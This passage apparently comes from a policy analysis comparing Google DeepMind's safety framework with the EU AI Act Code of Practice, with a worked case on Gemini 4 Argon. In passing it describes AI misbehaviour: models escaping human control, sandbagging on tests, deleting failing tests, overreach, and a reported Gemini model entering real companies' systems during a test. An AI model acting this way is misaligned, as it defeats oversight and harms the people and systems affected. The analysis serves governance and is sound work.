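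OpenAI's April 2025 policy is meant to limit this problem. Williams and colleagues report that OpenAI would lower its safeguards only if it had rigorously confirmed that a rival had released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would also have to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's, announce the change, and judge that overall risk would not meaningfully rise. Google sets no such conditions. Checking a rival's safeguards is difficult in any case, because companies keep some of them secret.

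Google treats rivals' models as one factor among several, but it rightly leaves them out when judging whether deployment mitigations are good enough for ML R&D and misalignment. If one model has a 1 percent chance of escaping human control, adding a second such model roughly doubles the chance that at least one escapes.

For misuse, though, the comparison undermines the fixed baseline of Google's levels, which is a world without generative AI. Google may still compare the model with other AI models when it decides whether to accept the risk, so it can accept one small increase after another.

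Williams and colleagues consider it unclear whether the Code permits this for safety mitigations. The Code lists the capabilities of other models on the market among the information a provider may gather. It also has two exemptions based on another model, one from security duties and one for similarly safe models, but a rival's closed, poorly protected model would not qualify Google for either. The better reading is that Google can consider rivals' models when estimating the harm, but cannot treat a risk as acceptable just because someone else is already taking it.

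### Use inside the company

When a model reaches a misuse level, Google must judge its deployment mitigations acceptable before deploying the model externally. Employees can use the model before that judgment, as long as it passes the security test. Google considers its baseline controls sufficient against misuse by insiders.

Google gives building internal security infrastructure as an example of high-risk internal deployment, but that category matters only for models at the stealth TCL or an ML R&D CCL. Oddly, this means a model that has reached only the cyber CCL could help build that infrastructure before anyone has decided whether its deployment mitigations are good enough.

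Measure 4.2 covers "use", which the Code's glossary defines as use by the signatory or anyone else. Google could reply that its general conclusion about insiders is itself a decision to accept the risk of internal use. That reply is fairly convincing for employees who might misuse a model, but it doesn't cover accidents, such as a model damaging a critical system while trying to repair it.

*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) treats it as an open question whether the Act itself covers internal use. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. But Recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Pistillo finds this argument for coverage fairly persuasive, because companies usually connect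 a model to tools and data before their staff use it. The recital exempts purely internal processes only if they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

This uncertainty matters most for a model that Google never releases. For a model it plans to sell, Pistillo notes that Measures 1.2 and 4.2 apply throughout the model's life, including before release. That period can last months. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and METR found in early 2026 that companies' best internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones.

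Measure 4.2 also covers further development, for which Google requires only the security test. This gap matters little for misuse, since outsiders have no access to the model during training. It could matter more for a model at an ML R&D CCL if training lets the model act on Google's computers.

### Weighing the benefits of open weights

Google may accept weaker security for a model at any level if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. A company gains little by guarding weights that it is about to publish. An open release is also an external deployment, so the model must still pass the test for deployment mitigations. Users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, so a dangerous model ought to fail that test, unless Google argued that similar models were already available.

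*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) supports that kind of argument in principle, since an open model adds little risk if it only repeats capabilities that are already cheap and accessible. But it finds that most evaluations do not systematically compare models with such baselines. It recommends retesting the affected parts of a model whenever the developer changes how it releases the model. Google requires a new full assessment only when a later version is materially more capable, so switching from paid access to open weights would not by itself trigger one.

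The Code's acceptance test does not mention benefits. The AI Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, so a benefit clearly counts if it reduces that harm. For example, if defenders used an open model to find and repair software flaws, fewer attacks would succeed, whereas cheaper software or faster drug research would not make an attack less likely.

Google could argue that people always judge a risk partly by what they gain from it, as when a patient accepts serious side effects from a drug that cures a fatal disease. This argument has some merit because the Code's objectives include support for innovation. But the patient receives both the benefit and the side effects, whereas an open model could help software companies while exposing hospitals to attack. Google's framework allows it to weigh such benefits but doesn't explain how it would do so. If Google wants to count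 them, the Code requires it to include them in its criteria and explain in advance why the resulting risk is acceptable.

An open release is also permanent, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Measure 4.2 relies partly on the provider's ability to restrict or withdraw a model, but Google could do neither after releasing the weights. Uncertain benefits should therefore count for less in this decision than in one Google could reverse.

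### Judging the overall risk

Google's rule covers each level a model has reached, but it has no step for adding the risks together. The Code requires a judgement on each risk and on the overall risk.

One reason for an overall judgement is simple accumulation. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster in each of four domains, and the four chances are independent. The chance of at least one disaster is nearly 4 percent:

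overall chance = 1 − (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 3.9%

These figures are invented. A provider that would accept 1 percent in each domain might still refuse 4 percent overall.

Risks can also reinforce each other. A model might fall just short of both the cyber CCL and the manipulation CCL. An attacker could still combine its persuasion and hacking skills, using it first to persuade an employee to reveal a password and then to move through the company's network. Under Google's rule, the model would pass automatically.

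Google recognises such connections. It describes ML R&D capabilities as a factor in several paths to harm, and its tests take account of general abilities such as reasoning and tool use. But the acceptance rule does not combine the results. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* also calls for more detail on how Google will assess overall risk, and suggests that Google publish risk reports, as Anthropic does. The Code does not prescribe a formula, so a reasoned paragraph on how the risks interact might be enough for a model with modest capabilities.

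### One invented model under both procedures

Suppose a provider finishes training a model in January. In February, tests show that the model has reached the cyber CCL and is just below the manipulation CCL. Staff want to use it immediately to build security tools, and the provider hopes to sell access in May. Its security meets Level 2+. By May, its safeguards block 90% of serious attempts at misuse, while those of an equally capable rival block 60%.

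For the Code, suppose also that the provider has already stated in its Framework that it will accept the cyber risk of a public release only if the safeguards block at least 95% of attempts. All these details are invented.

| Decision | Google's procedure | The Code |
|---|---|---|
| February: staff use | Allowed once the security test is passed | Allowed only if the provider finds the risks of this use acceptable |
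| May: public release | Needs a residual risk assessment and a safety case, which may cite the rival's weaker safeguards; approval is possible | Not allowed, because 90 is below the provider's own minimum of 95 |
| May: manipulation risk | Accepted, because the model is below the CCL | Considered on its own and as part of the overall risk |
| September: a new jailbreak cuts the blocking rate to 70 | The provider may update its assessment and safeguards | The provider must restore an acceptable level of risk, and restrict or withdraw the model if necessary |

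Under the Code, the provider could improve its safeguards in May, assess the model again and release it later. If it had originally set its minimum at 85 and justified that figure, it could have released the model in May. So the Code does not always allow less risk than Google's procedure, but it does hold the provider to a standard chosen before it had a finished product to sell. Google's governance body could approve or reject the release at 90, and either decision would be consistent with the published rule.

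### Verdicts on risk acceptance

| Duty | Verdict |
|---|---|
| State how tiers decide whether each risk is acceptable | Met in the text for models below every level; not shown in public for models that have reached one, because Google does not say how much remaining risk it accepts |
| Justify the criteria in advance | Met in the text for models below every level; not shown in public for others |
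| Judge the overall risk | Not shown in public |
| Release a model only if its risks are acceptable | Met in the text for Google's four domains, by Google's own undefined standard |
| Use a model internally only if its risks are acceptable | Met in the text for misuse by insiders, and for high-risk uses of models at the stealth TCL or an ML R&D CCL; not shown in public for other internal risks |
| Continue development only if the risks are acceptable | Met in the text for theft of the weights; not shown in public for other risks |
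| Restrict or withdraw a model whose risk becomes unacceptable | Not shown in public |
| Describe how outsiders influence the decision | Not shown in public |

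## Worked example: Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and opened it to the public on 13 October. According to press coverage, Google could not rule out that the model had reached two of the company's critical capability levels, one for CBRN and one for cyber attacks. Of the earlier Gemini models, only 2.5 Deep Think had raised similar doubt, and only for CBRN. Argon is therefore a harder test of both procedures than the earlier Flash models.

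### Why the model needed a full assessment

In September, Google DeepMind head Koray Kavukcuoglu announced Gemini 4 Argon, a frontier model for coding, office work and cyber defence (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 53 points on its general intelligence index, compared with 41 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 30 for Gemini 3.1 Pro (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). The firm attributed the gains to fewer hallucinations and stronger agentic abilities (carrying out long tasks with tools). Those abilities also matter for hacking and AI research.

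Google had cleared several Flash models by comparing them with 3.1 Pro, but that comparison is useless for Argon, which leads 3.1 Pro by 23 points. Because Argon was a new frontier model, the framework required a full assessment before its first external deployment. The lead also makes Argon very unlikely to qualify for the Code's exemption for similarly safe models with 3.1 Pro as the reference.

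The same scores show that progress can be uneven. Google's best score on the index rose by 11 points between February and early September, then by 12 points in four weeks. Part of the second increase comes from comparing a small model with a large one, and a general index does not measure dangerous capabilities. Still, a provider that had based its alert thresholds on the Flash models' rate of improvement would have had far less warning than it planned for.

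### CBRN, cyber and manipulation

Google DeepMind assessed the model separately against the CBRN CCL and the CBRN TCL, and ran additional tests with fixed sets of questions. It also checked whether the model recognised that it was being tested or deliberately did badly. The TCL result matters less if Google DeepMind could not rule out the CCL, because a model that may have reached the higher level may well have reached the lower one too, and the higher level brings stricter requirements.

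Press coverage says that Argon solved 12 of 12 simulated cyber attacks. The significance of this result depends on whether the attacks came from Google's older or newer test set. Gemini 3 Pro had already solved 11 of the 12 challenges in the older set, so a perfect score on that set would be a small step. But it had completed none of the whole attacks in the newer set, so if Argon's 12 were of that kind, Google's models went from solving none to solving all of them in under a year. The phrase "simulated attacks" fits the newer set better, but the number 12 fits the older one.

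Either way, a perfect score says little about how far the model's ability extends. Suppose the 12 challenges were a random sample of all attacks of similar difficulty. The lowest true success rate consistent with 12 successes, at 95 percent confidence, would be about 78 percent:

lowest plausible success rate = 0.05^(1 ÷ 12) ≈ 78%

The test could not show whether the model would succeed at nearly all such attacks or fail at a fifth of them. It also could not show how the model would do on harder targets, such as a company whose security staff were actively fighting back. A test that has become too easy for a model can support the claim that the model may have reached the CCL, but not that it has only just reached it.

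Manipulation is probably different, because Google seems to have judged the model to be below the manipulation CCL. The evidence for this is indirect. Google tested its misuse safeguards only for cyber attacks and CBRN, which would be an odd choice if it had also relied on safeguards to make a manipulation risk acceptable.

### How Google treated the doubt

The framework doesn't specify what happens when Google cannot rule out that a model has reached a misuse CCL. The closest precedent is Deep Think, whose status was also unclear when Google launched it with extra safeguards and a safety case.

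Google's conduct with Argon mostly fits that precedent. Its mitigations for the model include:

- training the model itself
- safeguards that act while the model is answering
- monitoring and account enforcement after launch
- "AI control", which generally means measures designed to work even if the model is misaligned
- a trusted-access programme for selected users.

Google then tested the misuse safeguards in two ways. Coverage evaluations presumably measure how much dangerous material the safeguards catch when people ask for it directly. Adversarial robustness tests measure how well the safeguards hold up against jailbreaks, because a filter with excellent coverage can still fail against a single clever prompt. Google also rates how severe a jailbreak is. A jailbreak that yields a few vague sentences about a pathogen is much less serious than one that yields a working protocol.

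Both kinds of test covered the two domains in which Google reportedly had doubts. If Google had treated the model as safely below the CCLs in those domains, its acceptance decision would not have depended on the safeguards, and it would have had less reason to test them so closely.

It is less clear whether this amounts to a safety case. A control argument needs a threat model, an estimate of what the model can do, and evidence that the safeguards would stop an attacker. The report has sections on each, but the term "safety case" does not appear in any heading in its misuse chapters. A reviewer would also want the report to connect these parts, for example by showing that the jailbreaks Google tried were as good as those the attackers in its threat model could produce.

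The framework requires a safety case only for a model that "reaches" a CCL, so Google could have avoided the requirement by reading that word strictly. Google should close this loophole by writing its Deep Think practice into the next version. It would be enough to add one sentence saying that a model counts as having reached a CCL when Google cannot rule out that it has.

### Cyber defenders first

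On 30 September, Google began giving the model to a select group of trusted cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program, Kovacs reported. These users got a version without cyber guardrails, while developers, businesses and consumers had to wait (Zorz, 2026, *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*). Artificial Analysis published its benchmark results the same day, so defenders were apparently not the only ones with access.

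A good reason to remove the guardrails for this group is that defenders looking for flaws to fix ask many of the same questions as attackers, so a model that refuses attackers will also refuse defenders. Kovacs reports that, according to Google, Argon found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use worldwide. A version that refused to look for such flaws would not have found it.

But for these users, Google gave up one of its main protections and relied more heavily on choosing the right people. Vetting does not prevent an attacker from taking over an honest user's account. Suppose each user has a 1 percent chance per year of losing control of a login, and the losses are independent:

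chance of at least one stolen login = 1 − 0.99^(number of users)

The chance is about 18 percent with 20 users and over 99 percent with 500. These figures are invented, and a stolen login does not necessarily lead to an attack, because Google can monitor accounts and close them. But they show that a trusted-access programme poses a different kind of risk as it grows. A provider that accepted the risk for a small pilot should reassess it before admitting hundreds of organisations.

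Both documents allow for such a programme, but neither exempts a restricted release from the acceptance decision. Fairwind would also be hard to fit into the exception that lets Google skip the full assessment for low-risk trials, since trustworthy recipients alone do not make it low-risk to deploy a model with strong hacking abilities and no cyber guardrails.

Thirteen days later, the second post titled *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced a wider release to developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers. A separate post on safety, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), followed two hours later.

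Thirteen days is long enough to find serious flaws but not to repair them everywhere, so the head start would have been much too short as the only protection. The stronger protection is the cyber guardrails on the version that the wider public was due to get. The value of the staged release therefore depends largely on how well those guardrails withstand jailbreaks. If an attacker could defeat them in the second week of October, defenders would have had less than two weeks' advantage.

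Google also had commercial reasons to keep the first stage short. Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) quotes a Reuters report that the October release followed months of delays and a leadership shake-up at DeepMind, and that Google was trying to regain ground from OpenAI and Anthropic. This doesn't show that Google cut its safety work short, but a limit on acceptable risk set beforehand is most useful under this kind of commercial pressure.

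### Stealth and alignment

To assess loss of control, Google tested the model against the ML R&D CCLs and the stealth TCL, then made broader judgements about AI research and about loss of control as a whole. It also assessed the model's alignment, including specification gaming (satisfying the letter of a task but not its purpose), cheating, and overreach (doing more than the user authorised).

These faults matter for the acceptance decision even when they are minor. A coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug has pursued a goal its user did not intend. It has not escaped human control, but a more capable model with the same tendency could do more damage.

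The alignment evidence matters more if the model has reached the stealth TCL. Google could then accept the risk on the ground that the model is very unlikely to have dangerous propensities. That argument would depend heavily on the alignment assessment, and evidence of cheating or overreach would weaken it. Below that level, the alignment results are useful but not essential.

Google lists the key assumptions behind its broader judgement on loss of control. This is good practice because it gives the company something specific to recheck. For example, an assumption that staff would notice unusual activity by an agent might hold in October but fail by spring if the number of agents had grown tenfold without a similar increase in the number of people watching them.

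### Whether AI has sped up Google's research

The October report found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI was automating some components of the work while humans remained involved.

*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that Google based the first finding partly on an internal capability index that had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes.

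The two findings are compatible, because speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as that part matters. Suppose writing code takes up 20 percent of the time in a research project, and AI makes it five times as fast:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 ÷ 5) ≈ 1.2

The project would finish only about 1.2 times as fast, because the researchers would still have to choose experiments, wait for training runs and interpret the results. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how AI could write most of a company's code without greatly speeding up its work.

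Kavukcuoglu gave a different impression in an interview published a few weeks later, on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in DeepMind's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026).

The remark does not necessarily contradict the report. AI can be a major cause of progress without making progress faster than before. Suppose a lab used to gain 10 points a year on some index. The easy ideas have run out, so its researchers alone would gain only 6, but with AI they still gain 10. AI would account for 40 percent of the gains, and the rate would not have changed. Under Google's definition, that lab has not reached the acceleration CCL, because the CCL is measured against historical rates of progress, not against what people could have achieved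 on their own.

The headline gives another possible explanation. A company can release models more often and improve each one by less, so faster releases don't necessarily mean faster growth in capability. Progress may also have sped up between October and late November.

Argon's own score is harder to reconcile because progress did exceed the trend. In October, Google attributed this to computing power and investment. If the "recent gains" mentioned in the November interview include Argon, AI was also a major factor. These causes are difficult to separate because a lab that buys more computing power can use some of it to run AI agents that improve the next model.

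Both statements came from people with an incentive to slant them. An executive competing for customers and staff benefits from saying the lab's AI improves itself. The executive's company also benefits from a formal finding that its model is below the CCL, because reaching the CCL would bring stricter requirements.

The October finding deserves more weight than the interview remark because it came from a structured assessment supported by measurements. The remark is not enough to show that Google has reached the acceleration CCL, but it does justify asking Google to repeat the assessment. Under the Code, Google would have to do so if the facts behind the remark gave it reasonable grounds to believe that its earlier justification no longer held. Google could settle much of the matter by publishing the years it uses as its historical baseline and the increase it would count as substantial.

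The automation CCL looks further off because humans remained involved, but the 88 percent figure alone would not prove this. The other 12 percent of code changes needed no human steering or contribution. If those changes were concentrated in one small team, AI might be close to automating that team's work. On the stricter reading of the CCL, a single automated team is enough to reach it, so Google would need figures for each team as well as the company-wide average.

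### Gemini 4 Argon under the Code

The Code's steps for this model come out as follows. The CBRN and cyber entries rely on the press accounts of Google's findings.

| Step | Gemini 4 Argon | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Tier reached | Possibly the CBRN and cyber CCLs; probably not the manipulation CCL; neither ML R&D CCL, going by Google's October findings | Met in the text, since Google commits to this assessment for new frontier models |
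| Tier not yet reached | The ML R&D CCLs and probably the manipulation CCL; no published level above the CBRN or cyber CCL | Met in the text for AI research and manipulation; not shown in public for CBRN and cyber if the model has reached those CCLs |
| Safety margin | Google tested safeguards in both doubtful domains without waiting for proof that the model had reached the CCLs; no alert threshold exists above those CCLs | Met in practice only for doubtful results; not shown in public for further growth in CBRN and cyber capabilities |
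| Mitigation | Training, safeguards during use, monitoring, account enforcement and trusted access, with tests of coverage and robustness for cyber and CBRN | Met in the text for developing and testing safeguards; met in practice only for staged access |
| Decision | Restricted release on 30 September, without cyber guardrails for vetted defenders; general release on 13 October | Met in the text for the duty to accept the risk before general release; not shown in public for a limit on remaining risk set in advance |

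## Writing the Model Report and submitting it to the AI Office

Commitment 7 requires a signatory to document its findings and decisions about a model in a Model Report and submit it to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. Google's framework does not mention a Model Report. The closest public equivalent is Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon, which is more than 90 pages long. The AI Office may have a fuller version.

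### What goes into a Model Report

Under Measure 7.1 of the European Commission's text, the signatory must describe the model's architecture, capabilities, propensities and affordances, how it trained the model, and how the model differs in these respects from the signatory's other models. It must also describe how people use the model and every version that is on the market or about to be, including how the versions differ in safeguards and risk. Finally, it must specify how it intends the model to behave, including the principles the model should follow, which of them take priority, the topics on which it should refuse, and the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message).

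Under Measure 7.2, the signatory justifies in detail why the risks are acceptable, explains how it decided to proceed, and lists the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. These conditions make the judgement easier to check later. For example, a provider might accept a cyber risk because its safeguards block 95 percent of attempts, and state that this reasoning would no longer hold if a jailbreak cut the rate to 90 percent. If such a jailbreak then appeared, the report would clearly need updating.

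Measure 7.3, by far the longest, covers the evidence, which includes the risk identification process, the risk models and estimates, and all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks. For each test, the signatory explains how it ran the test, drew out the model's abilities and scored the answers.

Scoring choices can change a result considerably. Martino Lena gives an example from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a request in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, reasoning that the model could have complied. A provider that counted refusals as failures would report a lower score for the same behaviour.

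The signatory must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection stops it from choosing only flattering examples, but five samples will often miss an uncommon problem. Suppose a software bug spoils one test run in ten:

chance that at least one sample shows the bug = 1 − 0.9^(number of samples)

The chance is about 41 percent with five samples and 96 percent with 30, so the AI Office can ask for more samples. A signatory must also include any run that materially affects the understanding of a risk, even if the random draw missed it.

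Under the rest of Measure 7.3, the signatory describes its safety mitigations and their limitations, its Security Goal, and how its security measures meet that goal. It also outlines how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, how future models may differ, and which new mitigations it is planning.

Under Measure 7.4, the Model Report also includes any available reports from external evaluators and security reviewers. Under Measure 7.5, the signatory tells the AI Office about material changes in the wider risk landscape, such as a much more efficient architecture or a chain of thought that humans find harder to read. According to Martino Lena, OpenAI reported this kind of change in the GPT-6 Astra card, where it said that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. A regulator that knows this can rely less on safeguards that depend on reading a model's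 reasoning.

A signatory can save some work by referring to documents the AI Office already has. It can also cover several models in one report if the assessment of one can't be understood without the others. Google's Flash models seem to qualify, because Google cleared several of them by comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### The public Argon report against the list

The table compares these requirements with the chapters on mitigations, misuse and loss of control in Google's report. It covers only the sections in those chapters, so some verdicts could be more favourable if there is relevant material elsewhere in the report.

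| Required in the Model Report | In the public Argon report | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Model description | Assessments of capabilities and alignment; about a page on training | Met in practice only for capabilities and propensities; Google usually covers architecture and data in its model cards |
| Versions and their differences | A section on trusted access and the Fairwind Program | Met in practice only |
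| Model specification | No section | Not shown in public |
| Why the risks are acceptable | Conclusions for each domain and for the misuse safeguards | Met in practice only for single domains; not shown in public for overall risk or safety margins |
| Conditions that would undo the reasons | Key assumptions for loss of control | Met in practice only for loss of control |
| How Google made the decision | No section | Not shown in public |
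| Risk identification | An overview of the framework assessment, but no section on the search for other risks | Not shown in public |
| Risk models | Threat models for all four domains | Met in practice only |
| Risk estimates | No section | Not shown in public |
| Evaluation results | Assessments in all four domains | Met in practice only |
| Five random samples from each evaluation | No section | Not shown in public |
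| Safety mitigations and their limits | A chapter on mitigations, plus tests of coverage and robustness | Met in practice only |
| Security Goal and security mitigations | No section | Not shown in public |
| Plans for the next six months | No section | Not shown in public |
| External reports | Sections on external testing for CBRN, cyber and manipulation | Met in practice only for Google's account of the tests; not shown in public for the evaluators' own reports |
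| Changes to the risk landscape | Findings on how far AI speeds up or automates AI research | Met in practice only for AI research |

Most of the gaps are unsurprising in a public document. Google's competitors would learn a lot from its plans for the next six months. Publishing random samples from some tests would be dangerous, because a real attacker could learn from a full record of a successful simulated attack. The samples would also take up far more space than the roughly two pages Google gives to its cyber CCL assessment. The AI Office needs both the plans and the samples, but the public doesn't.

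Measure 10.2 requires much less of the public version. Where systemic risk makes publication necessary, the signatory publishes a summary that describes the assessment results and the safety and security mitigations at a high level. Google's report gives much more detail than this on test results and safety mitigations.

Security is the exception, as none of the section headings in the "Safety and Security Mitigations" chapter concerns theft of the model's weights. Google has good reason to keep the details of its defences secret, but a high-level description would not weaken them. Google reportedly could not rule out that Argon had reached two CCLs, so it could have stated whether the model's security met Level 2+, the level it recommends for both.

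The list of key assumptions for loss of control is a good model for the other domains. Google could add a similar list for CBRN and cyber attacks, where its decision seems to have relied on safeguards that someone might defeat.

Even in a complete Model Report, the provider would decide what is relevant and how to describe it. To make these choices visible, Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points at which providers make value judgements, and that each provider state which decisions it made at those points. The office could then see, for instance, that one company counts refusals as successes while another counts them as failures.

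This would make reports easier to compare, though it would not show which choice was right. Companies might also fill in a long list with stock phrases. The random samples already help a little with the same problem, because they let the AI Office check some of the evidence without relying on the provider's interpretation.

### Google's own promise to inform governments

Google DeepMind's framework has a separate clause on disclosure. If Google assesses that a model has reached a CCL and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", it aims to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities where this will make frontier AI safer. The information may include the model's characteristics, test results and mitigation plans, subject to considerations about proprietary and sensitive material.

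The clause would rarely apply to a model that Google releases, because Google's acceptance rule allows external deployment only if the remaining risk is acceptable. A model with an unmitigated, material risk should therefore not reach the public. For example, even if Argon had definitely reached the CBRN and cyber CCLs, Google would have had no reason under the clause to tell any government, because it had added safeguards and judged the model fit for release. The Code still required Google to send the AI Office a full report.

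The clause is more useful for models that Google does not release. The Code ties the Model Report to placing a model on the market, so a dangerous model used only inside the company might never need one. Google's promise would cover that model if it had reached a CCL, and would also cover a released model whose safeguards later failed badly. The promise is a worthwhile addition to the Code, but it is weak because Google only "aims" to share the information and decides for itself whether the conditions are met.

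Before the Code existed, Google signed commitments at the Seoul AI summit under which companies would give their home governments details too sensitive to publish, as Fortune reported in April 2025. For Google, that meant the US government. The Code gives an EU regulator similar access, with much less room for exceptions. A signatory may redact its Model Report only where national security law requires it, not to protect commercial secrets. The AI Act requires the AI Office to keep the information confidential.

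### When the report is due

Under Measure 7.7, the signatory must submit the Model Report to the AI Office by the time it places the model on the market. It may take up to 15 business days longer if it sends an interim report without delay and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim report must give the reasons for proceeding and describe any changes to the risk landscape.

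The extra time is therefore for paperwork. A signatory must still finish its full assessment before placing the model on the market, and it can hardly justify the risks in an interim report if it has not yet measured them.

Under Measure 7.6, the grounds that require a new assessment also require an updated Model Report. The signatory must complete the update within a reasonable time and give it to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it. If the signatory itself changes the model, for example by adding a powerful new tool, it must finish any necessary update before offering the changed version. It must also update the report after each six-monthly reassessment of its most capable models.

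The Code counts serious incidents and near misses involving "the model or a similar model" as possible grounds for updating a Model Report. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google said on 18 September 2026 that a Gemini model had got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. The model had found information online and guessed login details as if they were part of the exercise. Google therefore had to consider whether the incident weakened its case for Gemini models already on the market, even if the one in the test was unreleased. Reporting a serious incident is a separate duty under Commitment 9.

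The timing also mattered because Google gave Argon to its first outside users 12 days later, without cyber guardrails. A good Model Report for Argon would explain why a similar mistake was unlikely during that programme, or why its effects would be limited. An agent searching for flaws in a hospital's software could do real harm if it misjudged which systems it had permission to enter.

### Whether the release to defenders started the clock

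Google's deadline depends on whether it placed Argon on the market on 30 September, when it gave selected cyber defenders access, or on 13 October, when it released the model widely.

| Step | If market placement was 30 September | If it was 13 October |
|---|---|---|
| Full or interim Model Report | 30 September | 13 October |
| Latest date for the full report after an interim one | 21 October | 3 November |
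| First six-monthly update, counted from placement | 30 March 2027 | 13 April 2027 |

The dates in the second row leave out public holidays. Google's public report is dated October 2026, and Dragan and Popa's post on the model's safety came out on 13 October. Neither date shows when the AI Office received its own report, which Google could have sent earlier.

Article 3 of the AI Act defines "placing on the market" as the first time a provider makes a model available on the EU market. Making it available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. The definition sets no minimum number of users and does not require the model to be open to everyone.

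Under that definition, the release of 30 September probably counts if any of the defenders were in the EU. They received the model to look for flaws in software, so they were using it rather than testing it. Google was also about to sell access to the same model, so the programme looks like part of a commercial launch even if the defenders paid nothing.

The Code supports this reading. Measure 5.1 lists limiting access to vetted users as a safety mitigation, and Measure 4.2 requires signatories to "restrict the making available on the market" where necessary, for example through usage restrictions. A provider that restricts a model in this way still makes it available to the remaining users.

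Google could reply that the programme was a final trial. The Act excludes research, testing and development before market placement, and Kavukcuoglu said on 30 September that the model was "rolling out soon". That argument would be strong for a firm that received early access only to run benchmarks. It is less convincing for security teams using the model in their own work, and a company should not be able to postpone its duties by calling a release a preview. If all the defenders were outside the EU, however, the wider release that Kavukcuoglu announced on 13 October would be the first that could count as market placement.

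A cautious provider would send the report by the earlier date. This would add little work, because the provider needs a finished assessment for the restricted release anyway. Measure 7.1 also lets one report describe both the current version and those about to follow, so a single report on 30 September could have covered the version without guardrails and the public one. Google would then have needed an update on 13 October only if something had changed in between.

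### What the AI Office can do with a poor report

The AI Office's powers under the AI Act get stronger step by step:

- **Article 91:** the office can demand documents and information.
- **Article 92:** it can evaluate the model itself and obtain access to it.
- **Article 93:** it can request corrective measures, including that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- **Article 101:** it can impose fines.

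In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) writes that all four take effect together after a one-year adjustment period.

Omitting an item from a Model Report does not lead directly to a fine, because the Code is voluntary and the fines are for breaches of the Act. But the AI Office can request the missing item under Article 91, and the provider must then answer. Article 101, as adopted in 2024, also allows fines for incomplete or misleading answers, so a provider can be fined if it leaves the item out again after a formal request.

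In a hypothetical case, a provider leaves the random samples from its cyber tests out of its Model Report. The AI Office asks for 30 of them and notices that the model often stopped because it had run out of attempts. The office then runs its own tests with ten times as many attempts, and the model succeeds at attacks that the provider had reported it could not carry out. The office asks the provider to strengthen its safeguards or restrict access, and the provider risks a fine if it refuses.

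The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3 percent limit applies to Google and any other company with turnover above €500 million.

These powers have limits. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can respond to a restriction by saying it has fixed the problem or moved to a different model. When companies release new models every few weeks, the office could finish evaluating a model after most users have switched to another.

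Lawyers also disagree about how far the powers reach before a model is on the market. The Commission told Soares that the duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) also says the Commission can evaluate models before release. But Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, pointed out to Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around concepts such as placing on the market. A provider can have duties during development even if the regulator's power to enforce them at that stage is uncertain. If the 30 September release did not count as placing the model on the market, that uncertainty also applied to Argon for the following 13 days.

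The AI Office can also learn about a poor report from insiders. It has launched a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The whistleblower tool may be the most useful of these for Model Reports, because employees who ran the tests can spot omissions that the public cannot see.

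### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office first used its new powers in late August, when it sent requests to AI developers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed this in an interview for the Euractiv article *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August. Mätzler dates the requests to 24 August.

Virkkunen said that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received questions about safety and security. The Commission wanted to know how they protect their models and physical infrastructure, how much access they give external evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules.

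It is not public whether Google received the safety questions. Virkkunen did not name any recipients, and Google was one of five companies that did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them.

The circumstantial evidence on whether Google received a request is mixed. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, writes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. This would suggest that Google was among them, since it develops some of the most advanced models. But Virkkunen said the requests did not go to every provider, because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them in previous months, and Google could have been one of those. A request would not in itself suggest wrongdoing, since gathering information is the usual first step in supervision.

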